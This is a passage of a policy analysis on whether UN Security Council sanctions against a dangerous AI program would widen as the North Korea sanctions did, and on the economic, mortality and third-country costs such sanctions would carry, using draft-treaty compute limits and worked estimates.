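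The public American position has not changed. On 28 October 2026 the 11 MSMT governments, including the United States, and the European Union again called for complete, verifiable and irreversible denuclearisation, and urged the Council's permanent members in particular to enforce the sanctions (The Korea Times, *S. Korea, US, partners reaffirm N. Korea denuclearization goal, back sanctions enforcement*, 2026). North Korea's foreign ministry replied that they could not prove their sanctions were effective (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026).

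The export bans, the oil limits and the order to send workers home remain legally binding. The 1718 Committee still maintains its sanctions list and amended one entry on 13 November 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

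## Whether measures against a dangerous AI program would widen in the same way

A dangerous AI program here means an effort to build or run an AI system that other states judge a threat to international peace and security. The Security Council would have to adopt measures against such a program before it could widen them. By late November 2026, the Council had agreed on very little about AI despite much discussion.

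### The Council and AI by late 2026

Britain chaired the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). In October 2024 the Council adopted its first statement specifically on technology and peace, promising to take scientific advances into account more systematically. Earlier drafts apparently encouraged the Secretary-General to cover such advances in his reports on particular crises, but negotiators removed this, according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). At the end of 2025 four Council members issued their own statement on AI without taking a position on how to govern it, as the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* points out.

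On 23 September 2026 the heads of three AI companies briefed the Council: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, told members that the dangers were "real and imminent", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. His list, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), includes no penalty for a government or company that refuses to comply.

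The United States opposed a global regulator at the same meeting. A day earlier, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. Russia had questioned in 2025 whether AI as a broad theme fell within the Council's mandate.

Latvia presided over the Council in November and made AI its main subject. Its ambassador said the Council did not intend to write global AI rules, which she regarded as the General Assembly's job, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. A new informal expert group on technology first met on 18 November. Six days later the Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked the Council for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and a multilateral framework with independent oversight,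 according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had tried and failed to start negotiations on one in Geneva the week before.

Morocco made the suggestion closest to a binding Council measure in September 2025, when it proposed that the Council consider something like resolution 1540 for AI in the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. Resolution 1540, adopted under Chapter VII in 2004, requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from such groups. China has also asked the Council to give priority to terrorists' misuse of AI, and India raised the same danger in the November debate, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). The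 Council could probably agree most easily on measures against this danger. But Morocco did not offer a draft, and resolution 1540 imposes duties on all states without sanctioning any of them.

The UN Charter would probably allow sanctions over AI. As Security Council Report explains, the Charter's rules on threats to the peace concern effects, whatever technology causes them, and in 2014 the Council declared an Ebola outbreak such a threat. Article 41 lets the Council interrupt "other means of communication", which arguably covers digital networks. But the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* finds that what AI means for declaring a threat to the peace is still poorly worked out. According to the paper, the permanent members are also too divided to create a dedicated AI body.

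These divisions are weaker evidence about sanctions than they seem. A presidential statement needs the agreement of all 15 members, while a sanctions resolution needs nine votes and no veto. A government that opposes global AI rules might still vote to stop a particular program in a country it distrusts.

### Enforcement in proposed AI agreements

The most detailed proposal here would work outside the UN. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The paper defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would ban AI training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs, and would require approval and monitoring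 for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

Countries outside the treaty would first lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, the coalition would turn to diplomacy and economic sanctions, and then to other means of disrupting the work. The paper's overview also mentions visa bans. It does not specify which goods or banks the sanctions would cover, or what would trigger them beyond a finding that someone is working towards superintelligence.

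The chip ban is much more specific, and a country that joins and accepts inspection can keep using its chips. The Council never made North Korea such a clear offer.

But the chip ban is also broad from the start. It covers goods tied to the danger, as a targeted measure would, but it applies to every large buyer in a non-member country, including hospital networks and weather services. The draft also treats any unauthorised AI development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent. The Council took more than a decade to reach a similar position on whole sectors of North Korea's trade.

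In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) put much less weight on punishment. They argue that a race to superintelligence could start a war, produce a system nobody controls, or give whoever controls it too much power at home. Governments that understand this should prefer mutual restraint, and would race only if they expected others to. The paper calls this a trust dilemma and proposes verification as the remedy.

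A small example with invented numbers shows why verification could do most of the work. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both sides at 2, and holding back while the other side races at 1. If it thinks the other side will hold back with probability p, its expected results are:

restraint: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is better whenever p, the probability that the other government also shows restraint, is above one half, so inspections that make cheating hard to hide could be enough. A sanction that reduces a racing government's payoff by s lowers the required probability to (1 − s)/2, so sanctions can make up for some missing trust. But if the government values racing alone at 4 and mutual restraint at 3, racing is better by 1 at every value of p. Inspections then have no effect unless racing also carries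 a penalty larger than 1.

The argument for light enforcement therefore depends on governments sharing the fear. A leader who believes that superintelligence would obey him, or that only it can keep him in power, has the second set of values. Kim Jong Un seems to have thought about nuclear weapons in roughly this way.

The two papers also disagree about how easily dangerous AI work can be separated from civilian use, which affects whether measures would widen. Katzke and Futerman say a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Scher and colleagues see no clear line even between AI chips and other advanced chips, and they want inspectors inside data centres because the same hardware can run an existing chatbot or train a new system. They are more convincing on this, at least about hardware. If a chip sold to a bank can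 end up training a dangerous model, there is a reason to restrict the bank's chips from the start.

### A possible sequence

The hypothetical sequence below applies the logic of the North Korean resolutions to an AI program that depends on compute. Neither the Security Council nor Scher and colleagues have proposed it.

| Measures | North Korean parallel | What could lead to the next measures |
|---|---|---|
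| Ban on AI chips and chipmaking tools | Bans on nuclear and missile goods | Smuggling, and chips rented abroad |
| Asset freezes and travel bans on named laboratories and people | The 1718 Committee's sanctions list | Front companies, and staff who change employers |
| Ban on selling cloud services to the country or buying AI services from it | Limits on coal and overseas workers | The state pays for the program from other income |
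| Ban on large transformers, turbines and cooling equipment, and on foreign capital for data centres | Limits on fuel, machinery and joint ventures | The state diverts power and money from civilian use |
| Bans on general exports and imports | The bans of August to December 2017 | |

The Council could easily combine the chip ban with the list of names, as it combined arms bans and asset freezes in 2006.

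Banning cloud services is the most natural extension, because a laboratory that cannot import chips can rent them abroad over the internet. A ban on buying the target's AI services would instead reduce its income, so it relies on the revenue argument.

A ban on electrical equipment would bring back the problem of the livelihood exemption. A large transformer can supply a data centre or a city's hospitals, so the Council would presumably allow sales for civilian use, and someone would have to check where the electricity went. If the seller's government accepted a signed promise from the importer, as China did with coal, the exemption would make the ban ineffective. If it insisted on inspectors, the target could refuse them and hospitals would lose the equipment.

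Once the measures extended to general trade, they would have little direct connection with AI. A ban on the country's fish exports, for example, would affect a laboratory only by reducing its funding.

### Four conditions behind the North Korean widening

Four conditions helped the Council widen its sanctions on North Korea. The weapons tests were public, and the permanent members could agree. The state could redirect civilian income to weapons. Most of the states imposing the sanctions, though not China, hardly traded with North Korea and so lost little.

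Nuclear tests are the feature of the North Korean case that is hardest to match in an AI program. Seismographs around the world record a nuclear explosion within minutes, and North Korea usually announced its tests. A training run gives no such signal, and although satellites and power records can show that a large data centre exists, they can't show what it is training. Security Council Report warns that the risks of new technologies may become apparent only once they are in wide use.

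A cyberattack or an AI system that escaped its operators' control would be a more likely trigger. But governments often cannot prove who ordered a cyberattack, and the Center on International Cooperation notes that the Council was designed to deal with identifiable actors. The remaining evidence would be intelligence, which the Council has reason to distrust because in February 2003 the United States presented it with intelligence about Iraqi weapons that turned out not to exist.

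The condition about income works differently for AI, because a fairly capable program can be cheap by a government's standards. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, and each performs up to 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips run at half speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the number needed to reach the treaty's 10^24 limit is:

10^24 ÷ (0.5 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 260

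At the same price per chip, 260 H100s cost about $8 million. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly four times as much computation, which brings the hardware to about $32 million. Staff, electricity and failed experiments would add a lot, and a program that aimed to overtake the leading companies would cost far more. But $32 million is about 13% of what North Korea earned from recorded exports in 2018, under the full bans. A government that prioritized such a program could pay for it under almost any trade sanctions.

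The table applies the four conditions to three kinds of target.

| Condition | Small isolated state | Permanent member | Private firm in a third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public trigger | Only after an incident or an announcement | Rivals would probably know, but would argue over proof | An incident, a leak or a whistleblower |
| Agreement among permanent members | Possible | Impossible against its will | Depends on the host country |
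| Income the state can redirect | Yes | Yes, on an enormous scale | Mostly the firm's own revenue |
| Low cost to sanctioning states | Yes | No | Often |

A dangerous AI program in a small, isolated state would be the closest parallel to North Korea. Neither Washington nor Beijing would want an unpredictable third government to have a system that could threaten them both, and most other countries would lose little by cutting that state off. If the program caused repeated incidents and the state kept obtaining chips, the Security Council could widen its sanctions round by round, much as it did in 2016 and 2017. But the state might have a protector, or gain one later, as North Korea did with Russia.

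A permanent member of the Council can veto sanctions on itself, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only in votes on peaceful settlement. Scher and colleagues identify the United States and China, both permanent members, as the centres of most frontier AI development. The programs most likely to be dangerous are therefore mostly in countries the Council cannot sanction.

The draft treaty has a similar weakness. The United States and China would initially be the only members of its Executive Council, which approves challenge inspections by consensus, so either could block an inspection of itself. The draft partly compensates by supporting each country's independent efforts to check on the other.

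If one great power came to fear another's AI program, sanctions might not be its main response. Katzke and Futerman expect espionage, and possibly cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres. Governments could also impose sanctions without the Security Council, as the United States and the European Union did against Iran, but these would be much more expensive to impose on an economy the size of China's or America's.

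The effect of sanctions on a private firm would depend heavily on its host government. The Council can freeze a company's assets by name, as it did with North Korea's main arms dealer in 2009. A host that agreed with the Council could close the laboratory under its own laws. A host that refused would become the target itself, and the case would turn into one of the other two cases. The firm might also move to another country. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant research skills, so a travel ban could do more damage to an AI laboratory than it did to a North Korean trading company.

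Morocco's idea is better suited to controlling private firms than country sanctions are. Under a resolution like 1540, every government would have to control AI laboratories on its own territory. The rules would then cover more countries, but not unrelated industries such as coal or textiles.

### Why the pattern might not repeat

The best reason to expect narrower sanctions is that an isolated state cannot make its own advanced AI chips, while North Korea has its own uranium. The chip industry is complex and concentrated in a few places. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure if today's chips and factories disappeared. A few supplier countries could therefore deny chips to a small state without asking the Council, whereas trade sanctions on North Korea depended on China.

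A UN ban would still be useful, because it would bind the countries that smugglers pass through as well as the ones that make chips. Smuggling is the main weakness of narrow denial. The 260 chips in the calculation above would fit in 33 ordinary eight-chip servers. North Korea's buyers obtained foreign missile parts under a UN embargo, and they could probably obtain that many servers. A program that needed tens of thousands of chips would be much harder to supply by smuggling, so narrow denial should work best against the largest programs. Denial would also have to begin before the target had stockpiled chips.

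The shortage of public triggers could also change the pattern. If a program stayed hidden, the Council would have no series of tests to respond to and might do nothing for years. Then a serious incident could frighten the permanent members into imposing broad sanctions all at once. The Council did this to Iraq in 1990, without trying narrower sanctions first. For a small state that caused a disaster, a sudden response like this seems at least as likely as five rounds of gradual widening. It would also leave no time to find out whether denying chips was enough.

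### How 22 months compares with AI progress

The Council took just under 22 months to get from its first mineral bans, in resolution 2270, to resolution 2397. Over the same length of time, the hardware needed to build a given AI system would shrink considerably. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year, as researchers found better methods. If that continued for 22 months, the total fall would be:

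3^(22/12) ≈ 7.5

If training a model took 10^24 operations when the Council passed its first resolution, training an equally capable one would take about 1.3 × 10^23 when it passed the last, 22 months later. The largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, would need four years at half speed for the first training run and a little over six months for the second. A chip ban that was strict enough at the start could be far too loose by the time the Council finished widening it.

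The factor of three is a 2024 estimate of average past progress. It leaves out the growing number of chips that developers use, so the most advanced systems improve faster than it implies. An isolated state would benefit only if it learned about the new methods, which is one reason the draft treaty restricts research as well as chips. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, almost as much as 22 months of average progress.

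Scher and colleagues also estimate how long a halt would last without enforcement. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The Council spent about that long writing its bans on North Korea, and the bans took longer to have their full effect.

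The 22 months also leave out the earlier years of targeted sanctions. But the Council could act within days of a test, and much of the delay came from waiting for North Korea to do something new. With AI, the Council might wait longer for an event it could agree on, while the program continued to improve.

The draft treaty tries to deal with this by letting its chief administrator immediately tighten the limits on training, chip clusters and research if waiting would be dangerous. Such a change lasts 30 days, after which the United States and China must both approve it.

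## What economy-wide pressure over AI would cost

If the Security Council cut off a country's general trade to stop an AI program, it would harm the country's residents, the states that gave up the trade, third countries that depended on it, and anyone who needed the same chips for medicine or science. Researchers have measured the harm sanctions do to residents across many countries. Estimates for the other three groups involve much more guesswork.

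### Lost growth

Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2015), in *The impact of UN and US economic sanctions on GDP growth*, studied 160 countries between 1976 and 2012, 67 of which came under economic sanctions. They found that UN sanctions lowered annual growth in GDP per person by more than 2 percentage points. The effect lasted ten years and added up to a loss of 25.5%, compared with 13.4% for US sanctions.

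Their basic model is a regression of this form:

growth = country effect + year effect + a × UN + b × US + controls

The variable UN equals 1 in years when UN sanctions are in force and 0 otherwise, so the coefficient a measures how much growth changes in those years. The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries, and the year effect accounts for shocks such as world recessions. The controls include war, repression, democracy and openness to trade.

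Neuenkirch and Neumeier's 2014 working paper of the same title also sorts UN sanctions by severity. In its estimates, near-total embargoes reduce annual growth by 5.3 percentage points, and fuel embargoes or limits on primary commodities reduce it by 3.4. The estimate for arms embargoes and travel bans is 1.7 points, which is hard to believe because an arms embargo does not stop a country from selling its coffee or copper. More likely, many of these countries were deteriorating in ways that the controls did not capture.

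Neuenkirch and Neumeier tried to rule this out by looking at 13 countries that avoided a Council resolution because of a veto. Growth in those countries did not fall significantly, but they include France, Britain, China and Israel, which are poor comparisons for Liberia or Haiti. The estimate for near-total embargoes is also based on only about 24 country-years.

The same two economists, with a co-author, later found a much smaller effect. In *The Economic Effects of International Sanctions*, Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2021) compared sanctioned countries with countries that had only been threatened with sanctions, and checked whether growth was already falling beforehand. GDP per person dropped by about 4% over the first two years of sanctions and did not recover in the three years after they ended. Threats can also scare off investors, so this comparison may understate the damage.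 Kim and colleagues cite a 2019 study of trade sanctions by other economists in which the largest income loss was also 4%, in Iran.

The 4% figure is the more believable average, though it mixes mild sanctions with severe ones and is probably too low for an embargo. Gutmann and colleagues also found that financial sanctions and unilateral US sanctions caused most of the damage. In an AI case, much of the harm could therefore come before the Council banned any ordinary trade. If the Council froze a few laboratories' assets and banks then refused the whole country's business, as they did with North Korea, exporters with no link to AI would lose their customers.

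### Deaths

*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) estimates that unilateral US and EU sanctions caused 564,258 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95% confidence interval of about 368,000 to 761,000), or 3.6% of all deaths in the sanctioned countries. Children under five account for about half of the estimated deaths from sanctions of all kinds since 1970.

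The study, published in The Lancet Global Health, covers 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. For each age group, Rodríguez and colleagues compared death rates with and without sanctions, giving more weight to unsanctioned cases that resembled the sanctioned ones. Death rates were not already rising before sanctions began. Economic sanctions raised infant mortality by about 6% in the first three years and by about 10% from the seventh year on.

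They also used votes in the UN General Assembly as a natural experiment. The United States and the EU are more likely to sanction governments that vote differently from them, and a UN vote should not by itself affect infant deaths in the country that cast it. But governments hostile to Washington may also run their economies and hospitals differently, which could bias the results. The results mostly held after controlling for economic policy, but controls cannot fully rule out this problem.

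For UN sanctions, by contrast, none of the 14 main estimates was statistically significant, and six pointed towards fewer deaths. Rodríguez and colleagues warn against concluding that UN sanctions are harmless, since the data are also compatible with a substantial number of deaths. Most UN sanctions of recent decades aimed to spare civilians, so the average is weak evidence about the few that shut down whole industries. The total of 564,258 doesn't help estimate deaths in North Korea either, because the unilateral category leaves out countries also under UN sanctions at the time.

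Other research contradicts the UN result. *Beyond national resilience* (Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues, 2025), a letter responding to the study, cites earlier work by Gutmann and his co-authors in which UN sanctions shortened lives more than US sanctions did. *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm* (Majdzadeh, 2026) reports that the average loss from UN sanctions in that work was 1.2 to 1.4 years of life expectancy.

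Majdzadeh, who also co-wrote the first letter, thinks Iran complicates both findings. Iran has been under some of the longest and broadest sanctions in the world, but its life expectancy did not clearly shift when they changed. He suggests the harm appeared instead as medicine shortages, interrupted treatment and higher bills for families. A middle-income country with a working health system may also withstand sanctions better than the cross-country averages imply. A country able to run a serious AI program would probably be more like Iran than Haiti.

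### A $500 billion economy

The table applies several estimates to an invented country of 50 million people with a GDP of $500 billion, a fifth of it from manufacturing. The estimate for North Korea is the 15.3% loss of real income, which covers manufacturing only.

| Estimate | Loss |
|---|---|
| Average for all sanctions, 4% of GDP | $20 billion a year |
| North Korean loss, manufacturing only | $15.3 billion a year |
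| North Korean loss, whole economy | $76.5 billion a year |
| Average for UN sanctions, 25.5% of GDP | $127.5 billion a year after ten years |

If the North Korean loss applied to the whole economy, it would be $1,530 per person each year, out of an average income of $10,000. The second row is closer to what the research supports, because nobody has shown that farms and services lose as much as factories.

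The North Korean rate could be too high for this country. Kim and colleagues found that North Koreans could not easily replace foreign goods with their own. Their measure of how readily buyers switch is 1.4, compared with around 6 in some trade research. A country with more varied industry could replace more of what it lost. It could also have a neighbour that keeps trading with it. Russia's output fell by only 1% to 2% in 2022, under the broadest Western sanctions ever placed on a large economy, and then grew for two years, partly because China and India kept buying its oil.

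There are also reasons to expect a larger loss. The North Korean model assumes that exports equal 25% of GDP. Many mid-sized economies export twice that share, and they could also lose foreign investment and bank credit, which North Korea had almost none of. North Korea's large trade deficit also reduced its losses. Without that deficit, manufacturing output would have fallen by an estimated 22% instead of 12.9%. A 22% fall across the invented country's whole economy would cost $110 billion a year.

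The cost depends mostly on whether the sanctioned country's neighbours enforce the bans. An open economy could easily lose more than $76.5 billion a year if they do, but the loss could be nearer $20 billion if a large neighbour does not.

The estimate for unilateral sanctions implies extra deaths of about 0.02% of the population a year, or 10,000 people in a country of 50 million. The separate estimate for UN sanctions is too uncertain to rule out zero extra deaths.

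### What the sanctioning states would lose

Most governments that voted to ban trade with North Korea had almost no such trade to lose. Banning trade with a country that has advanced AI would cost far more. The table shows goods trade (exports plus imports) in rounded customs figures.

| Country | Total trade | Compared with North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 2016 | $6.5 billion | |
| Russia, 2021 | $790 billion | 120 times |
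| South Korea, 2024 | $1.3 trillion | 200 times |
| China, 2024 | $6.2 trillion | 950 times |

Suppose sanctions stopped 90% of this trade, and the rest of the world lost 10 cents for each dollar stopped because buyers had to use more expensive suppliers and sellers had to accept lower prices. The 10-cent figure is invented, and the real one would be higher for goods that are hard to replace. The rest of the world would then lose about $0.6 billion a year from cutting off North Korea, about $117 billion from cutting off South Korea, and about $560 billion from cutting off China.

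The sanctions on Russia after 2022 show how quickly the countries imposing sanctions can face costs of their own. Russia had supplied about 45% of the EU's imported gas. Gas prices in Europe reached record levels in August 2022, and European governments set aside more than €600 billion to protect households and companies from energy costs. Most of this was not the direct result of sanctions, since the EU had not banned Russian pipeline gas. Russia cut the flow itself, and any target that sells something essential can retaliate in a similar way. North Korea had no comparable export to withhold, but a country that makes a large share of the world's chips or batteries would.

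Chip controls are much cheaper for the countries that impose them. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use, and reported that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of chips that quarter. Its total revenue for the quarter was still $44.1 billion, 69% more than a year earlier. When buyers elsewhere are short of chips, a manufacturer can sell its future output to them. In a weaker market the same restriction would hurt more, and lost customers may switch to a rival permanently.

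These losses also fall on a few companies, whereas a general trade ban hits farmers, carmakers and shops in every participating state. Governments would therefore find a chip ban easier to maintain for years.

### Third countries

Article 50 of the UN Charter addresses the harm that sanctions do to states other than their target. It lets a state with special economic problems caused by Security Council measures consult the Council about a solution, but gives it no right to compensation. Twenty-one states consulted the Council over the 1990 embargo on Iraq, including Jordan, which had relied on Iraqi oil and trade.

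Some third countries gain from sanctions, as Russia and Mongolia did when China stopped buying North Korean coal. AI sanctions would probably hurt countries that assemble goods from the target's parts, send workers there, or run their public services on its cloud systems.

Neighbouring countries could also lose access to chips they were still allowed to buy. A seller that feared punishment for chips re-exported across a border might refuse to sell to the whole region, as banks refused to process lawful payments for aid to North Korea. Universities with no connection to the AI program would then be unable to buy from that seller. There seems to be no good estimate of how large these losses would be.

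### Medicine, research and other civilian computing

A limit on training does not have to reduce the computing available to hospitals or scientists. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, a leading company uses 50% of its computing for research on stronger models, 5% for safety and 45% for serving customers. If the company gave the 50% to customers instead, they would have about twice as much computing. But people would go without the better systems that the research would have produced, including any that might have found new medicines.

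Scher and colleagues accept this loss in their draft treaty, along with costs to industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead in AI, and the risk of leaking secrets to inspectors. They try to limit the loss with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars, and they hope that controls built into chips will eventually allow more civilian work with fewer inspections. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a workshop paper, notes that most proposals provide for an eventual end to the restrictions because broad limits prevent so many possible benefits.

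A sanctioned country would lose much more than a treaty member would, because it could not buy the chips at all. An exemption for medicine would be harder to write than the ones for North Korea, because chips sent to a hospital could be training a banned model within a day, whereas a syringe delivered to a clinic is no use to a missile program. Someone would have to monitor the chips for years after approving the hospital's application.

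A better exemption would let hospitals and universities rent computing from approved data centres abroad. No chips would enter the country, and the supplier could see roughly how much computing they used and could cut them off. The Council would have to exempt this access from any ban on cloud services. CEPR's *The Human Consequences of Economic Sanctions* finds in its case studies that humanitarian exceptions fail to offset the wider damage, and cloud access for a few hospitals would not replace a country's lost export income.

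### How much risk the sanctions would have to remove

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that governments already accept strict rules in fields such as nuclear power to prevent far smaller disasters. Anyone who shares this estimate would accept a large economic loss to reduce the risk.

Critics of sanctions object that the loss is nearly certain, while the benefit depends on what the target government decides. Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues cite the principle that any infringement of rights must strike a reasonable balance between its aim and the harm to people. Hazel Smith's criteria for North Korea also require that the measures be likely to work and that milder ones be insufficient.

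A rough calculation shows where the two sides part. Suppose that economy-wide sanctions last five years and kill 10,000 people a year in the invented country, or 50,000 altogether. Call r the chance that its AI program would kill all 8.2 billion people on Earth, in a case where no other program would have done so anyway. Call s the chance that the sanctions prevent this. On a simple count of lives, the sanctions are worth imposing if:

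r × s × 8.2 billion > 50,000

| Risk from this program (r) | Chance of success needed (s) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.006% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.001% | 61% |
| 0.0005% | more than 100%, so never |

If the risk of disaster is 10%, a one in 16,000 chance of success is enough to justify the embargo. This should reassure supporters, but it should also worry them, because the same calculation would justify an embargo a hundred times as deadly with only a 0.6% chance of working. If the feared disaster is large enough, the calculation puts almost no limit on what a government may do to a population.

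The 10% figure is also too high for most targets. It is a common estimate of the extinction risk from all future AI advances, and much of that risk comes from the leading developers. For a small state two years behind them, r would be far lower, since other programs would reach any dangerous level first. Nobody can reliably tell whether it is 0.1% or 0.001%, and the table shows that this difference can change the conclusion.

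The evidence about s is slightly better. Neuenkirch and Neumeier cite research in which economic sanctions failed to achieve their aims in 65% to 95% of cases. With a success rate of 5%, the sanctions in the example would be worth imposing if r were above about 0.012%, or 1 in 8,200. But most of those cases involved smaller demands than giving up a program that a government thinks it needs to survive, and North Korea did not meet that demand.

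It is fairer to compare a general trade ban with a chip ban alone. If a chip ban had a 30% chance of stopping the program and a general trade ban raised that to 31%, the 50,000 deaths would add only one percentage point to the chance of success. The risk would then have to exceed 0.06% to justify the trade ban. The trade ban might also add nothing, and it could lower the chance of success if economic collapse led the government to expel inspectors or hide the program.

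Sanctions might buy delay even if the target never complied. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause used for safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. These are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a year of safety research multiplies the later hazard by about 0.36. Applied to a starting risk of 10%, this gives:

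hazard before: −ln(1 − 0.10) = 0.105

hazard after: 0.105 × 0.36 = 0.038

risk after: 1 − e^(−0.038) = 3.7%

A year's delay would therefore be extremely valuable if the leading developers stopped and used the time for safety research, but it would achieve very little if only one small country were delayed.

Economic pressure may also be a poor way to delay an AI program. In Gan's model, a country six months behind the leader at first gets about 81% of its progress from methods that spread from the leader and 19% from its own research. Because research output rises with the square root of computing power, halving the follower's own research would require removing three-quarters of its research computing, and this would slow its progress by only about 9% at first. The effect would grow as the gap closed and the follower had less to copy. These shares depend on the scenario's assumptions, but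 a trade ban that made the country poorer without keeping new methods from it would probably delay it by months rather than years.

Gan also estimates how long a voluntary pause between two rivals could last. As computing power grows, a secret project could reach the frontier sooner, so inspections have to become more intensive and eventually cost more than the governments gain from the pause. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If those numbers are roughly right, spending money to make inspections cheaper could keep two willing governments in compliance for about another year without making either population poorer, but it would not help with a government that refused to let inspectors in.
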